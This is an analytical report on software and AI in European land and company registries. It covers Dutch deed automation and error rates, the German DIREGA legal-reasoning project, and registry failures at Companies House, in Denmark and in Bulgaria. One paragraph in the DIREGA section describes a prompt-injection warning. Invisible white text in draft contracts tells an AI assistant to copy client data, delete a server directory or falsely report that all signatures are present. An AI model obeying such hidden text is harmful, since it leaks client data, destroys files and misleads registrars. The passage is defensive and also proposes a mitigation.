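The number of deeds varies with the housing market. It fell from 1,082,800 in 2021 to 746,900 in 2023, according to *The use of AI in the registration process* (Johannes, 2024). At an automated share of 40%, software processed about 300,000 deeds in 2023 without an employee. Quarterly figures from the KNB, the Dutch notaries' association, add up to about 394,000 mortgages and 368,000 transfers in 2025 (*Factsheet akten vierde kwartaal 2025*). If the automated share has not changed, software still processes roughly 300,000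 deeds a year.

### The notary as the person involved

The Dutch government does not think Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits this procedure. It argues that a person always takes part, because the notary enters the intended legal effect. It still wants an explicit legal basis for automatic processing, so that the law matches what the Kadaster and notaries already do.

The argument is fairly convincing where the software only copies what the notary entered. If the notary writes that a bank gets a €300,000 mortgage on a particular flat, and the key register then shows exactly that, a person has determined the content. The argument is weaker where the software itself determines something, such as whether the free part contains a right of way. The notary has finished the deed by then and presumably does not review the result before it takes effect.

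Notaries are also poorly placed to catch their own mistakes. A notary who has entered the wrong one of two similar flats will probably overlook the error when signing. A registry employee might notice it, but no employee looks at the deed in the automatic procedure. As in Hungary and New Zealand, automation has moved much of the human check to an earlier stage and made it depend on one professional.

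Dutch law makes it fairly easy for a victim to know whom to sue. The Kadaster is liable to third parties for mistakes in updating the key register, whether an employee or a program made them. Notaries who want to use the models must sign a contract with the Kadaster. If a notary wrongly puts a registrable fact in the free part and the software misses it, the Kadaster compensates anyone who suffers a loss and can recover the money from the notary. The victim does not have to prove which of them was at fault.

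### Dutch deeds that need an employee

For deeds that do not follow a template, the Kadaster uses machine-learning models to extract the data, and an employee decides what to do with it. According to the Algorithm Register's *Act AI* page (a machine translation of "Deed AI"), a language model from the University of Groningen finds people's names. Models that the Kadaster trained itself find organisations, addresses and property descriptions, and classify the type of deed. The system also uses some written text patterns.

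Extracting data from deeds is hard because a deed can mention several plots for different reasons. A deed of sale might name the plot being sold, a neighbour's plot that a shared path crosses, and the larger plot from which surveyors once divided both. Vos (2025) reports in *AI in practice at KadAIster* that data extraction took five years to reach human-level performance, and that the difficulty was interpreting context.

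In an interview in ELRA's *A Year Marked by Initiatives & Challenges* (2025), the Kadaster registrar Doris Smudde says that an employee reads the deed, reviews the data that the system proposes, and corrects it if necessary before the key register changes. This order is sensible, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest that some employees will read a deed less carefully when the system's proposed data is already on the screen. The Kadaster already checks 5% of the deeds that staff process, so it could test this by comparing the error rates of similar deeds processed with and without the system's suggestions.

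In 2024 the Kadaster was also working on replacing one-twelfth of the training texts each month so that the models would keep up with new deeds. This would help with changes in notaries' wording. But if the correct answers for the new texts came from data that employees had approved, the models would learn to repeat any errors the employees had missed.

According to Johannes, the Kadaster's first priority for AI was improving what it calls the signal, a mark in the key register showing that a change to a plot is coming. The Kadaster adds the mark when a deed arrives, before anyone has processed it, and aims to do so by nine o'clock the next morning. For seizures that arrive during most of the working day, it has one hour.

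Vos describes three learned models that work together on this. The first finds mentions of real property in a passage, the second classifies whether a sentence contains property relevant to the deed, and the third classifies whether the deed as a whole is suitable for automatic signalling. The Kadaster requires 99.5% accuracy, and using several models is meant to keep uncertain deeds out of the automatic route.

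It is reasonable to let a learned model produce signals without human involvement, because a signal only warns people that a deed has arrived. A false signal may worry an owner or delay a sale until an employee processes the deed. A missing signal could be more serious, since a bank that consults the key register before the deed is processed would not learn of an earlier mortgage.

The *Land Registry* page of the public Algorithm Register lists five Kadaster systems, but not the main program that checks the model documents. The five include the two deed systems, one that helps rebuild the cadastral map from old survey records, and an experimental chatbot. The Kadaster describes both deed systems as having minimal risk and no negative effect on society, and has left the impact assessment field empty.

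Another Dutch algorithm selects text from notarial deeds to monitor their registration and collect taxes. The algorithm register lists it as "impactful" and records a data protection impact assessment for it. It is not obvious why a program that helps determine what the land register shows should be in a lower category.

Owners can learn from the entries whether a person checks the result, which is more than many registries publish. But the entries contain no error rates, so they don't show how much that check matters.

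### How often the Dutch register is wrong

Van der Vlist and De Man report that in 2024 the data on owners and their rights was 99.7% complete and correct, above the Kadaster's target of 99.5%. This figure describes the key register as a whole and does not show whether software or staff made more of the errors. It may also count individual pieces of data instead of deeds. If it does mean that 3 in every 1,000 deeds contained an error, a year with 750,000 deeds would produce 2,250 faulty ones.

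The government says automatically processed deeds need fewer corrections. This is plausible, because nobody has to retype a name or an amount. But the software receives the standard deeds and employees receive the complicated ones. An employee who processed only standard mortgages would also make fewer mistakes than a colleague who handled the rest. A fair test would compare software and employees on the same type of deed.

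People can ask the Kadaster to correct data that it has copied wrongly from a deed. They made 23,236 correction requests in 2020 and 16,922 in 2023, a drop of 27%. But the number of deeds also fell by 27%, so there were about 23 requests per 1,000 deeds in both years. The drop is therefore not evidence that automation made the register more accurate. In 2024 the Kadaster upheld 10,646 of 16,782 requests, or 63%. Some of these probably concerned entries that were years old.

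The Kadaster relies mainly on samples and audits to find errors that no one reports. It checks 2% of automatically processed deeds, or about 6,000 of 300,000. If a badly written rule affects 3,000 deeds in a year, the sample will contain about 60 of them, and staff will almost certainly notice. If the rule affects only 30 deeds, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 45%.

Each error in a 2% sample also represents about 50 in the full set, on average, so it is important that staff look for the others. The Kadaster told the evaluators that it could do better at checking whether an error is "the tip of the iceberg". Several of Van der Vlist and De Man's interviewees said that follow-up took too long or that people who had reported a problem heard nothing back. The law also requires an external audit of the key register every three years, and the 2022 audit was a year late.

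In the Dutch system, software transfers data from hundreds of thousands of standard deeds a year, apparently with few copying errors. Checking a sample of register entries against the deeds can find such errors, but it can't establish whether the deeds were sound or how many of them a careful registrar would have questioned.

None of this is evidence that staff would have done better. In the Kadaster's customer survey, notaries asked the agency to assess deeds more consistently, which suggests that its employees do not always reach the same result. A program would at least apply the same rule to each deed.

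Copying errors may become more serious. The Kadaster is trying to make the key register reflect the legal position as completely as possible, and the evaluators observe that the Dutch system is taking on more features of a system like Germany's. A wrong entry in the key register can do more harm if more people rely on it without reading the deeds.

### Mortgages in Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden both began with mortgages. When Finland's National Land Survey answered the 2023 questionnaire, its software could decide two types of application by itself, applications for a mortgage and applications to transfer an electronic mortgage document. The software checks that the applicant owns the property and that nothing in the register prevents approval. Both checks compare the application with data the registry already has, so written rules are enough, and Finnish law allows fully automated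 decisions to use only such rules.

Mortgages are a natural starting point for automation because the recorded owner is burdening their own property. If the software wrongly approves an application, the person most likely to suffer is usually the applicant, who will receive the decision. A sale, by contrast, takes property away from somebody. The Finnish registry still planned to automate title registration in simple cases.

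Which cases count as simple matters a great deal. A sale needs much the same checks as a mortgage if the buyer and seller have both signed electronically and the seller is the recorded owner, though even then it is only as safe as the electronic signatures. When three children inherit a house, somebody may have to read a will and establish whether there is a fourth child.

Sweden reported automatic decisions for some categories of application, again mainly mortgages. Its system probably uses written rules too, since the survey did not class it as AI. The Swedish registry also named breaches of the GDPR and unlawful or wrong decisions as risks. These descriptions date from 2023, so both countries may automate more now. The descriptions contain no volumes or error rates comparable with the Dutch figures.

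### Changes to company data

Company registries can automate the entry of a change, the search for abuse afterwards, or both. Hungary's new procedure, which starts in 2027, automates most entries.

The Netherlands has automated part of the search for abuse of companies and other legal entities. According to the country's Algorithm Register, an algorithm estimates the probability that someone is abusing an entity after a relevant change, such as the arrival of a new director. Staff then assess the entities with the highest probabilities, and the algorithm does not decide what is entered in the company register.

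Either written rules or a learned model could produce such a ranking. With written rules, people might give a company points for changing directors three times in a month or for sharing an address with hundreds of others. A learned model would learn combinations of features from past cases of abuse.

Some selection is unavoidable because there are so many companies. According to the KNB, Dutch notaries founded about 81,000 private limited companies in 2025 alone. Suppose 80,000 companies report changes, criminals are behind 160 of them, and staff can assess 800. If the ranking puts 100 of the 160 among those 800, staff can find most of the abuse by looking at 1% of the companies.

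But 60 abused companies remain among the 79,200 that nobody assesses, and, as with the Dutch land register, the authority can't find out how many it has missed by counting the cases its system catches. If staff assessed another 800 of these companies at random, they would find 0.6 cases of abuse on average. They could easily find none and conclude that the ranking misses almost nothing.

Scoring a change after it has been registered is also too late to protect some victims. Like the court supervision planned in Hungary, it leaves a false director time to sign a loan. A registry that automated both entries and scoring could reduce this risk by scoring changes before entering them and holding back the few most suspicious, though this would delay some honest companies.

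### Registrars' plans for AI

ELRA set up a working group on AI in 2025, with 20 members and Vos as coordinator. It is preparing voluntary guidelines for registries in the EU and plans to give ELRA's board a first draft of its report in 2027. By June 2026 the group had provisionally concluded that AI should support registrars and not replace them, that nobody should treat AI as a person, and that registries should distinguish between automated and assisted decisions (ELRA, *AI Working Group*, 2026).

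It considers AI suitable mostly for preparatory work, such as checking whether an application is complete, extracting data, working through checklists, and comparing what an employee has typed with the text of the deed. AI could also translate legal terms, summarise documents, help move a registry's records to a new system, and help the public understand the register.

The group has doubts about some of its own suggestions. Software that prevents typing errors might introduce reading errors. The group also asks which details a summary should keep and which it can leave out. A summary of a long power of attorney might well omit the one clause that limits it. The group warns that an unusual layout can mislead AI, that models still produce fabricated information, and that registrars may trust them too much. It tentatively suggests gamification to counter this over-reliance, which could mean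 rewarding registrars for finding planted errors.

These conclusions are professional opinion, and registrars have an obvious interest in the view that AI should not replace them. The group has not published a test showing that registrars who use AI make fewer mistakes than software alone. But its members know the work, and the tasks they consider suitable for AI are largely those the Kadaster already does with learned models.

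The guidelines will have to explain what supporting a registrar means in practice. Vos has said that if registries use AI, the registrar should have "meaningful oversight in all cases". If this means that a registrar must look at every application, the Kadaster's procedure for standard deeds would not qualify. ELRA counted that procedure as AI in its 2023 survey, though one could argue that it is not AI because it follows written rules. One could also argue that a registrar oversees the procedure by approving the models and text patterns, but then "meaningful oversight" would allow software to process hundreds of thousands of deeds that no registrar reads.

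The province of Trento, in northern Italy, keeps a land book inherited from Austrian law, while most of Italy uses a system modelled on France's. Trento's registry staff hold views similar to the working group's. De Gaetano (2026), in *AI Application Perspectives in Land Registration*, reports that staff in an internal survey welcomed AI as an administrative assistant but wanted people to keep the final legal validation. They also asked for training because they feared relying on AI uncritically.

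Trento is now focusing on a chatbot for the public. Citizens can easily obtain an extract from the land book, but many do not understand its old legal vocabulary. The chatbot is meant to explain terms such as *intavolazione*, the entry of a right in the land book, and to answer questions like "Is there a mortgage on this house?" at any hour. The registry also wants it to alert people when a new decree affects their case.

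Explaining vocabulary carries little risk, because a poor explanation does not change anyone's rights and the citizen can ask an official. Answering the question about the mortgage is riskier, because a buyer who trusts a chatbot that overlooks a mortgage is probably no better protected than one who trusts a faulty extract. The chatbot could reduce this risk by showing the relevant entry next to its answer and telling the buyer to get an official extract before signing.

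## Trials of AI in the legal examination of company filings

Most of the software that registries use today copies data, compares it with the register or sorts files. DIREGA, short for *Digitaler Registerassistent* (digital register assistant), is an attempt to automate the legal examination itself. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Bavaria are running the project from March 2024 to February 2027, according to the *Digitaler Registerassistent* page of KWARC, one of the research groups involved. Germany's Federal Chamber of Notaries pays for it, and the Bavarian justice ministry supplies files from the state's company registers.

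Notaries would be the first users of DIREGA. At present, a notary sends the court the documents and some structured data, and no program checks whether the filing meets the legal conditions. If it has a defect, the court replies with an interim order and the notary tries again. DIREGA would point out the defect before the notary files. In *DIREGA*, Adrian, Basaran and colleagues want to fully automate "soft cases" and support a human decision in "hard cases".

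### From a filing to a proposed decision

On a poster with the same title, Adrian, Basaran and colleagues divide the process into six steps. The notary submits a filing to the software, which extracts facts such as the new director's name and who signed. It combines these facts with a formal version of register law. A reasoning program then either finds the filing acceptable or lists its problems, and another component turns the result into readable text. The notary can correct the filing, or send it to the court anyway if they disagree with the software.

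Experimental software is fairly safe to use here because the court still examines the filing. The team has also considered a corresponding version for the courts, which would be riskier. If a notary and a registrar each miss 10% of defects, and their mistakes are independent, about 1% of defects get past both. If both rely on the same program, which misses 10% of defects, and neither checks any further, 10% get past both.

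Adrian, Maier and colleagues (2024) report in *DIREGA* that the Bavarian database contains 1,219,814 cases, 445,023 register entries and 11,917,322 documents. The database has no field for why a court objected to a filing. Courts explain their objections in the text of interim orders, so the team has to extract the reasons from that text.

The team prepared 120,000 interim orders and wrote search patterns for the courts' stock phrases. One pattern, roughly "the following obstacle prevents registration", matched about 51,000 orders. Another, for requests to the notary, matched more than 18,000. About 12,000 of these requests were for an advance payment of costs, while only about 70 were for a current list of shareholders. In 24 cases the court asked the notary to excuse a mistake. A model trained on the unsorted orders might learn mainly to recognise unpaid fees.

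Search patterns need little computing power, behave predictably and cannot report a defect that the text does not mention. But they miss any wording that their developers did not expect. The team therefore also uses language models, which take an order and return the problem, a suggested solution and the deadline. In 2024 the team expected a system based only on language models to be prone to fabrication. Models have improved a great deal since, so the comparison may now be different. Because the files contain personal data, the team could experiment with them in 2024 only on computers without internet access, which limited its choice of models.

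### Appointing Johnny Cash

The reasoning program uses s(CASP), a language in which people write down facts and rules. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) explains that s(CASP) starts from a question, works backwards through only the rules that bear on it, and produces a justification along with the answer. A registrar who has to give reasons for a refusal needs that justification. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) points out that purely logical methods often establish only whether a conclusion follows.

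In *Maschinelles Schließen mit s(CASP)*, Adrian, Evert and colleagues demonstrate the method on Cash Glücksspiele Erlangen GmbH, a fictional gambling company that appoints Johnny Cash as a managing director. Under German law, a managing director of a GmbH (private limited company) must be a human being, must not have certain convictions or be banned from the trade, and must be appointed by the shareholders, usually in a resolution.

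The program has three parts: the facts of the case, such as "Cash signed the application"; the legal rules, each with a conclusion and its conditions; and a dictionary that gives every condition a German sentence with gaps for names. To find out whether the court may enter Cash as director, the program tries to prove each condition by breaking it down into smaller ones until it reaches the facts. If it succeeds, it prints the German sentences in the same order, joined by "because".

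The table simplifies this output and adds what a person would still have to ask.

| Condition | Reason the program gives | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The right court has the filing | Fürth's register lists the company under number HRB 30456 | Hardly anything |
| The application asks for something the court can enter | It requests the entry of a new director | Hardly anything |
| The details are complete | The file contains Cash's personal details and a declaration that no conviction or ban stands in the way | Whether the declaration is true |
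| The right people signed | Cash signed and may represent the company alone | Where this authority comes from |
| The necessary documents are there | The file includes the shareholders' resolution | Whether the resolution is genuine |
| The documents are consistent | They do not contradict each other | Whether the software read them correctly |
| The resolution is valid | The company's articles contain no special rules, all shareholders signed, and there was a majority | Whether the list of shareholders was right on the day of the vote |

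The reason about signatures appears to derive Cash's authority to sign from the powers described in the application itself. German law lets a new director sign because the appointment takes effect before it is entered in the register, but only if the shareholders' resolution is valid. A registrar who reads the printout knows that the signature depends on the resolution and can check the resolution first.

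The program can also explain why a filing fails. If Cash has not made the declaration, for example, it prints that the declaration is missing. But it finds only one ground for refusal at a time. To get a full list, the team uses a separate script that adds the missing item to the facts, as if the notary had supplied it, and runs the program again. Without this step, a notary whose filing had three defects might have to correct and resubmit it three times.

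Rules that require counting cause more trouble. If the articles require a director to sign together with two others, the program has to find at least three authorised signatures, but in a company with six directors nobody can list the right three in advance. The team's solution can count the signatures, but it cannot explain a refusal, and even its explanation for an approval is hard to understand. Majority votes have the same problem, and some shareholders also have more votes than others. A registrar who wants to check the result has to count the signatures or votes again.

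Dates are difficult too. If the shareholders voted in April and one of them sold their share in May, a program that reads the current shareholder list will look for the wrong person's signature. Adrian and colleagues think they could model the sequence of events in s(CASP), but the software would have to extract more dates from the documents.

The articles of association are probably the hardest part to examine, because founders have a lot of freedom in writing them. According to Adrian and colleagues, most mistakes in practice come from conflicts between the resolution and the articles, for instance when shareholders give a director wider powers than the articles permit. The team sorts powers of representation into four standard groups, such as directors who may act alone and directors who need one colleague's signature, but accepts that some clauses will fit none of them. The software then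 has to detect these unusual clauses, because if it assigns one to the nearest group, the logic will process the wrong rule without raising an error.

Other attempts to turn law into code have had similar limits. *A NIS2 pan-European registry for identifying and classifying essential and important entities* (2025) describes a program that applies the classification rules of an EU cybersecurity directive. The program cannot determine whether another directive covers an organisation, or apply criteria from national law, unless someone supplies that information.

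### When a fact is missing

s(CASP) has two ways of handling "not". A rule can require proof that something is false, or it can treat something as false if the program has failed to prove it. The second way is convenient because no filing lists everything that did not happen. But it makes the result depend on how well the software has read the documents.

Suppose Cash's signature is so faint in the scan that the software fails to detect it and proposes a refusal. The notary complains. Now suppose the rules presume that a company's articles contain no special voting requirement unless the software finds one. If the software misses a clause on page 14 that requires a three-quarters majority, it approves a resolution that only 60% supported, and nobody complains.

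s(CASP) has a remedy. Developers can mark a fact as uncertain, and the printed reasons then state openly what the program has assumed, so that a person can check it. The team did not use this function in the Cash example. A registry that adopted such a program would want it for every presumption that works in the applicant's favour.

The team's slides from October 2024 spell the gambling company "Glückspiele", and the later paper spells it "Glücksspiele". Any reader would recognise the same company, but a logic program treats the two spellings as different companies unless someone specifies that they are the same. Such mistakes at least tend to stop the proof, so a person notices them.

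### What the team has measured

The Cash example shows that the logic works, but not that the software can examine a real filing, because the researchers typed in the facts by hand. They planned to generate the facts automatically from the documents later, and that step would presumably produce a large share of the errors.

The project's papers give no figure for how often it examines filings correctly. As of spring 2025, DIREGA's list of articles (*Aufsätze*) contained two, and neither was an accuracy study. The team has prepared a test of its methods. Three legal experts classified the reasons for rejection in interim orders about shareholder lists, and the team plans to use their answers to compare the methods. According to workshop slides (DIREGA, 2026), by January 2026 the team was also working on changes of address and on checking articles of association.

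In related work, researchers at the same university report that their software finds more than 99% of the names, dates, addresses and similar details that must be removed from certain local court judgments before publication. But those judgments concerned tenancy and traffic law, and recognising a name is much easier than deciding whether the person named may sign for a company.

Software that extracts each fact with 99% accuracy can still make errors in many filings. If the examination of a filing depends on 20 extracted facts and the errors are independent, only about 82% of filings will have all 20 facts right. At 99.9% per fact, the share rises to 98%. A registry should therefore ask for accuracy per filing, and for separate figures on wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The risk of an error somewhere in a filing is one reason to have an employee compare the extracted data with the document,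 as the Dutch Kadaster does for deeds that do not follow a template.

The workshop slides argue that suppliers of high-risk AI will have to test it on many cases and disclose how they measured its quality, and that "gut feeling" and satisfied customers will not be enough. They add that the quality of symbolic methods follows from their formal correctness, but this is true only of the reasoning step. A formally correct program can still apply an outdated rule, or the right rule to a misread document.

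*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study from another area of law, gives some idea of what to expect when AI examines company filings. It compared language models' reasoning with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The models leaned towards finding a violation, the more common outcome. They also relied too heavily on national courts' findings, even those later overturned, and gave vague conclusions where the Court had been firm.

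In one case the Court had accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies sent to prisoners. The models weighed the interests superficially and scored poorly on this. Company filings are more standardised than human-rights cases, so models may do better on them. The tendency to follow the majority is still a concern for registries, because past registry decisions can be very one-sided.

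### A question the courts have not settled

In a limited partnership, at least one partner is liable for all the firm's debts, while the limited partners risk only a fixed sum. Suppose a father transfers his limited partner's share to his daughter but keeps a usufruct that gives him 80% of the income from it. The family asks the court to enter the usufruct in the company register so that creditors can see who receives the income.

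No statute settled whether such entries were allowed. Higher regional courts allowed them in Stuttgart in 2013 and Oldenburg in 2015, but refused them in Munich in 2016 and Cologne in 2019. Osman Anil Basaran, a lawyer on the research team, said in a February 2026 talk that Germany's highest civil court had still not decided the question.

Bavarian register courts refused 18 of the 20 such applications that Adrian and colleagues found. The team had searched the Munich files for the word "usufruct" and found it in 146 applications, most of them about something else. They then looked up the relevant cases by hand.

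A program that refused every such application would match 90% of these decisions but only two of the four published rulings. A program can therefore score highly on past decisions without having learned anything about the legal question.

A model trained on these files would also learn from only one place and period. The files end in 2016, so they contain nothing about the Cologne ruling and hardly any decisions made after the Munich one. If a court in Stuttgart bought the model, the model would probably recommend refusals that contradict the rulings of that region's higher court.

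Over time, such a model could make the practice harder to change. Suppose registrars refuse 90% of these applications without the software and 97% when it always recommends refusal. When the developers retrain the model on the new decisions, the case for refusal will look stronger, although nobody has added an argument. Notaries and courts already settle many of these cases in informal conversations. If software warned notaries that an application was hopeless, even fewer would file one and fewer families would appeal, so the highest court might never get the chance to decide.

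Consistency has some value in a register, since a family is arguably better off with a predictable refusal than with an unpredictable decision. This applies especially in the Munich area, where refusals have followed the higher court's view since 2016. But a model that has learned only outcomes cannot check whether the reasons for a ruling apply to a new case. Registrars can read those reasons and notice when a case differs, for example because a father also kept the right to vote on the firm's business.

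Training a model on the text of the rulings would help only up to a point, because the model is unlikely to learn an argument that none of them contains. The four courts broadly agreed that the relevant questions were whether the holder of the usufruct has rights and duties towards outsiders, whether the holder resembles a partner, and whether outsiders need the information. As far as Adrian and colleagues could see, none of the courts considered money laundering or people who hold shares as a front for somebody else, although both have become more important in recent years.

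### Can rules do better?

A rule-based program would not copy the 18 refusals, but it needs a rule. Adrian and colleagues therefore tried to write down the unwritten rule behind the rulings. In their version, a court can enter a fact if a statute provides for it or if there is a "significant need" for the information in business and legal dealings. A programmer could write this in a few lines of s(CASP), but the user would still have to tell the program whether there is a significant need, which is what the courts disagree about.

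The team is considering several ways around this. One is to model the arguments for and against so that the program generates every consistent position, including those the courts have taken. But the courts differ mainly in how much weight they give each consideration, and most existing methods need the considerations to be ranked in advance. Another option is inductive logic programming, which derives general rules from a small number of carefully prepared examples. A lawyer could at least inspect the derived rule and reject it, but many different rules would fit the four rulings available.

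A more modest design would find the relevant rulings and leave the choice to the registrar. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a larger system for Dutch insolvency law that includes a similar step. The system retrieves relevant passages from 846 decisions, which its developers selected from more than 270,000 on civil law. For the usufruct, a registry could show all four rulings side by side, without a recommendation. The experiments on fact-checking suggest that people make better use of evidence when the software does not also give a conclusion.

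### Checking a rule and checking a model

A person can read a rule and object to it. For simple cases, the DIREGA team prefers to keep the code as close as possible to the wording of the statute, so that lawyers and programmers can go through it together. If they find a mistake, they can correct the rule that caused it.

However, someone has to keep a rule-based program's rules up to date. When Germany's partnership law changed on 1 January 2024, such a program would have needed new rules by that morning. If a registry cut the maintenance budget, its program might print clear, confident-sounding reasons based on repealed law. A registrar who knew about the reform would at least see the mistake in those reasons.

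A model trained only on the Munich files would have had no training data on the new law, and developers could not update it by correcting a single line. They can give a language model the text of a new statute, but they would still have to test whether it applies the statute or relies on what it learned in training.

Learned models are better than hand-written patterns at reading varied wording. One notary writes that a director "may always act alone", another that "her signature suffices even if the company has other directors". People can hardly write a pattern for every such phrase, but a language model will usually interpret both correctly. When it misinterprets a clause, its answer may be as fluent as a correct one.

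DIREGA combines the two, which seems sensible, but a reading error can go unnoticed when the proof built on it is logically valid. If a language model misreads the articles as letting Cash act alone, the program will print "because Cash may represent the company alone", and every later step will follow logically from that error. A registry could reduce this risk by showing the passage from the articles next to the printed reason. The registrar would then have a short list of facts to verify, but would still get no warning about clauses the program has no rule for.

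Fraudsters might also exploit the reading step. At the January 2026 workshop, the team warned notaries about draft contracts that contain instructions to an AI assistant in invisible white text. In their example, the text tells the assistant to copy client data into the document and then delete a server directory. It could also tell the assistant to report that all the signatures are present. A registrar looking at the same page would see nothing wrong. Having the assistant read an image of the page instead of the original file would remove most such hidden text.

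### Who would decide

Bavaria's justice minister, Georg Eisenreich, supports the project on the condition that "in the end a person always decides". The Bavarian Ministry of Justice's press release *Digitaler Registerassistent für Notariate* (2024) lists judges and *Rechtspfleger* as well as notaries among the people the assistant should support. The researchers were a little less definite in the February 2026 talk, where Basaran joked that the team wanted to learn how to replace lawyers "mercilessly" and then changed the wording on the slide to "support".

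The minister's condition is compatible with the goal of fully automating soft cases as long as notaries use the software and a court officer still examines each filing. If courts used the software for appointments like Cash's, an officer would have to approve each one to satisfy the condition. There may be fewer officers to do this, since Germans born in 1964, the country's largest birth cohort, start to retire in 2029, according to the project's timeline.

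## Documented errors in registers and automated administration

In one of the best-documented registry errors, a clerk at Companies House, the United Kingdom's company registry, wrongly recorded in 2009 that a steel company was in liquidation. The company collapsed, and its former managing director sued. The High Court's *Sebry v Companies House* (2015) sets out in detail how the mistake happened. A rule that a person always decides, like the one Bavaria's justice minister wants, would not have prevented the clerk's error.

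### A winding-up order against the wrong company

On 28 January 2009 a court ordered the winding-up of Taylor and Son Limited, a Manchester company. The order reached Companies House without a company number. A clerk searched the register by name, overlooked an "s", and on 20 February recorded the order against Taylor and Sons Limited, an unrelated firm in South Wales.

A computer system stored and published the entry, but the clerk decided which company the order concerned. He had 33 years' experience and processed about 200 documents that day, or roughly one every two minutes. The judge did not think this pace fully explained the mistake, because the workload was normal and mistakes were very rare.

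A Companies House policy from 2003 told staff to reject winding-up orders without a company number, which should have prevented the error. The clerk estimated that 40% to 60% of orders had no number, and staff usually looked it up themselves so that the information reached the register quickly. He knew of the policy but thought it was training material, which he believed he did not need after so many years. No manager had told him otherwise. The judge blamed management for this and faulted the clerk only for misreading the name.

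The Official Receiver's office, which handles compulsory liquidations, had already confused the same two companies. On the day of the order, its staff phoned the wrong managing director. They later agreed to pay his company's legal fees for sorting out the mistake, but did not think to send Companies House the right company's registration number.

Because of that earlier confusion, the company's accountant was watching the register and noticed the false entry on Monday morning. Companies House removed it from its online services by 14:39 that day. But on Saturday it had already sent the information to subscribers to its bulk data products, including the credit agencies Experian and Equifax. The software could not automatically send them a correction. Staff marked the change in one product on 10 March, but two others had no function for altering information.

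Suppliers who heard the rumour refused further credit, and the company ran out of cash and entered administration, an insolvency procedure, on 9 April. The day before the false entry, its bank had formally agreed to lend it another £750,000, which helped convince the judge that the error had caused the collapse. The claim was for about £9 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *The £9 million Companies House typo* (2015).

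Fairly simple software could have prevented this. A program that enforced the 2003 policy would have rejected the order, and one that compared the names letter by letter would have detected the "s". A program that allowed for small spelling differences, as many search tools do, might also have selected the wrong company. Companies House now requires the number, and the people who send orders have learned to supply it.

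Automation made the error harder to undo because subscribers automatically received the false entry but not the correction. Private copies of registers are still common. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) handled a complaint from a representative of several companies, who alleged that North Data, whose online database reproduces current and former register entries, had wrongly failed to erase his data. A registry that corrects an entry therefore needs to know who has received the old version.

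### Denmark's digital land register

In 2009 Denmark replaced paper land registration at local courts with a digital system run by one new court in Hobro. Software was meant to process straightforward applications, and staff would handle the rest. The change led to a backlog and long delays for people buying, selling or mortgaging homes.

*Notat til Statsrevisorerne om beretning om det digitale tinglysningsprojekt* (2013), by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, reports that the digital land registration project had to save the work of 200 full-time employees from the day it started, launch all at once, and move the work to Hobro. The auditors found that nobody had carefully calculated how many staff the new court would need. Too few people were left to deal with the difficult applications, though those people may have been competent.

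The project's budget grew from 487.6 million to 753.9 million kroner. The Danish Court Administration attributed 119.1 million of the overrun to savings that had not materialised as expected. By 2012 the system was working well. The average processing time had fallen from 8.1 days in 2009 to 0.4 days, and the court dealt with 99.9% of applications within ten days.

An average of 8.1 days can conceal much longer waits, which would have mattered to anyone paying for two homes. For example, if nine applications in ten took two days and the tenth took 63, the average would be 8.1 days.

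Danske BOLIGadvokater's *Tinglysningskaos 2009-2010*, a leaflet by an association of housing lawyers, invited people who had lost money to join a group action against the state. A judgment published by Danmarks Domstole, the Danish courts, contains an argument against strict liability, which would make the state pay without proof of fault. According to this argument, Parliament had introduced the system by law, and it affected everyone in Denmark without exposing any one group to a special risk. Arguably, though, people moving house that autumn bore most of the losses. Under a fault-based rule, they would have to show that the planning was negligent, which is harder than pointing to one late application.

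Danish courts also made human mistakes. Justitsministeriet, the Danish justice ministry, answered a parliamentary question about a man who bought a property for 3.6 million kroner at a forced auction. Because of an error by the court in Roskilde, he never became the registered owner, but he still owed the money he had borrowed to buy it. In November 2012 a Copenhagen court held the Court Administration liable, and the case went to appeal. Someone also left out a minus sign in front of 9.9 million kroner in the digital project's accounts before the ministry sent them to parliament.

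### A software defect at Companies House

For five months, a defect in Companies House's online filing service, WebFiling, let some users view and file information for companies they had no connection with. According to Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026), an update on 11 October 2025 introduced the defect. A logged-in user who carried out a particular sequence of actions could see directors' home addresses and full dates of birth, and could file new accounts or change a company's directors without its consent.

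The service used the login to check that a user could act for a company, so a filing made this way would presumably have looked normal. Companies House learned of the problem on Friday 13 March 2026, closed the service that afternoon, and reopened it on Monday morning after testing.

In its first statement, in mid-March, Companies House (2026) said it had no reports of anyone accessing or changing data without permission. By 8 April its investigators had found a very small number of cases of unauthorised access or attempted changes, which they believed were linked. A lack of reports soon after a software fault is therefore little reassurance until someone has searched the logs.

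Companies House emailed every company and asked it to check its record. It also recommended a free service that alerts a company whenever someone files a document about it. An alert can limit the damage from a false director appointment, but it arrives after the filing and helps only if someone at the company reads it.

The closure also caused a smaller problem. The law requires a penalty for late accounts, and Companies House told companies that had missed a deadline during the closure to appeal against the penalty and include screenshots and the times of their failed attempts to file. An official could then consider what had happened, but the companies had to prove that they could not use a service the registry had closed.

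Other safeguards against company hijacking have improved. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had completed identity verification a year after it became mandatory. Liang's *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database* (2026) reports that the registry has also joined that database. These measures make it harder to register invented directors. They would have been less useful against the WebFiling defect, because a verified user could still have filed for the wrong company. Investigators would, however, have found that user more easily.

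### Personal data in the Bulgarian register

A registry can also harm someone by publishing too much personal information with a correct entry. In 2021 Bulgaria's Registration Agency published a new company's founding document exactly as received. The document showed a shareholder's identity number, identity card details, home address and signature, although the law did not require her to disclose all of this.

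She asked the agency to erase the data, and it did not reply. After a court told it to decide, the agency demanded a copy of the document with the unnecessary data blacked out. Six days later it erased most of the data without having received the copy. A Bulgarian court awarded her 500 leva, about €255, for her anxiety and feeling of powerlessness.

The agency appealed, and the Bulgarian court hearing the appeal referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata v OL* (2024), case C-200/23, the Court held that a registry is a controller of the personal data it publishes, even if the applicant included more than the law requires. The registry may not have a blanket policy of refusing erasure requests that come without a redacted copy. A brief loss of control over personal data can justify compensation if the person shows that it caused actual damage,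 however slight.

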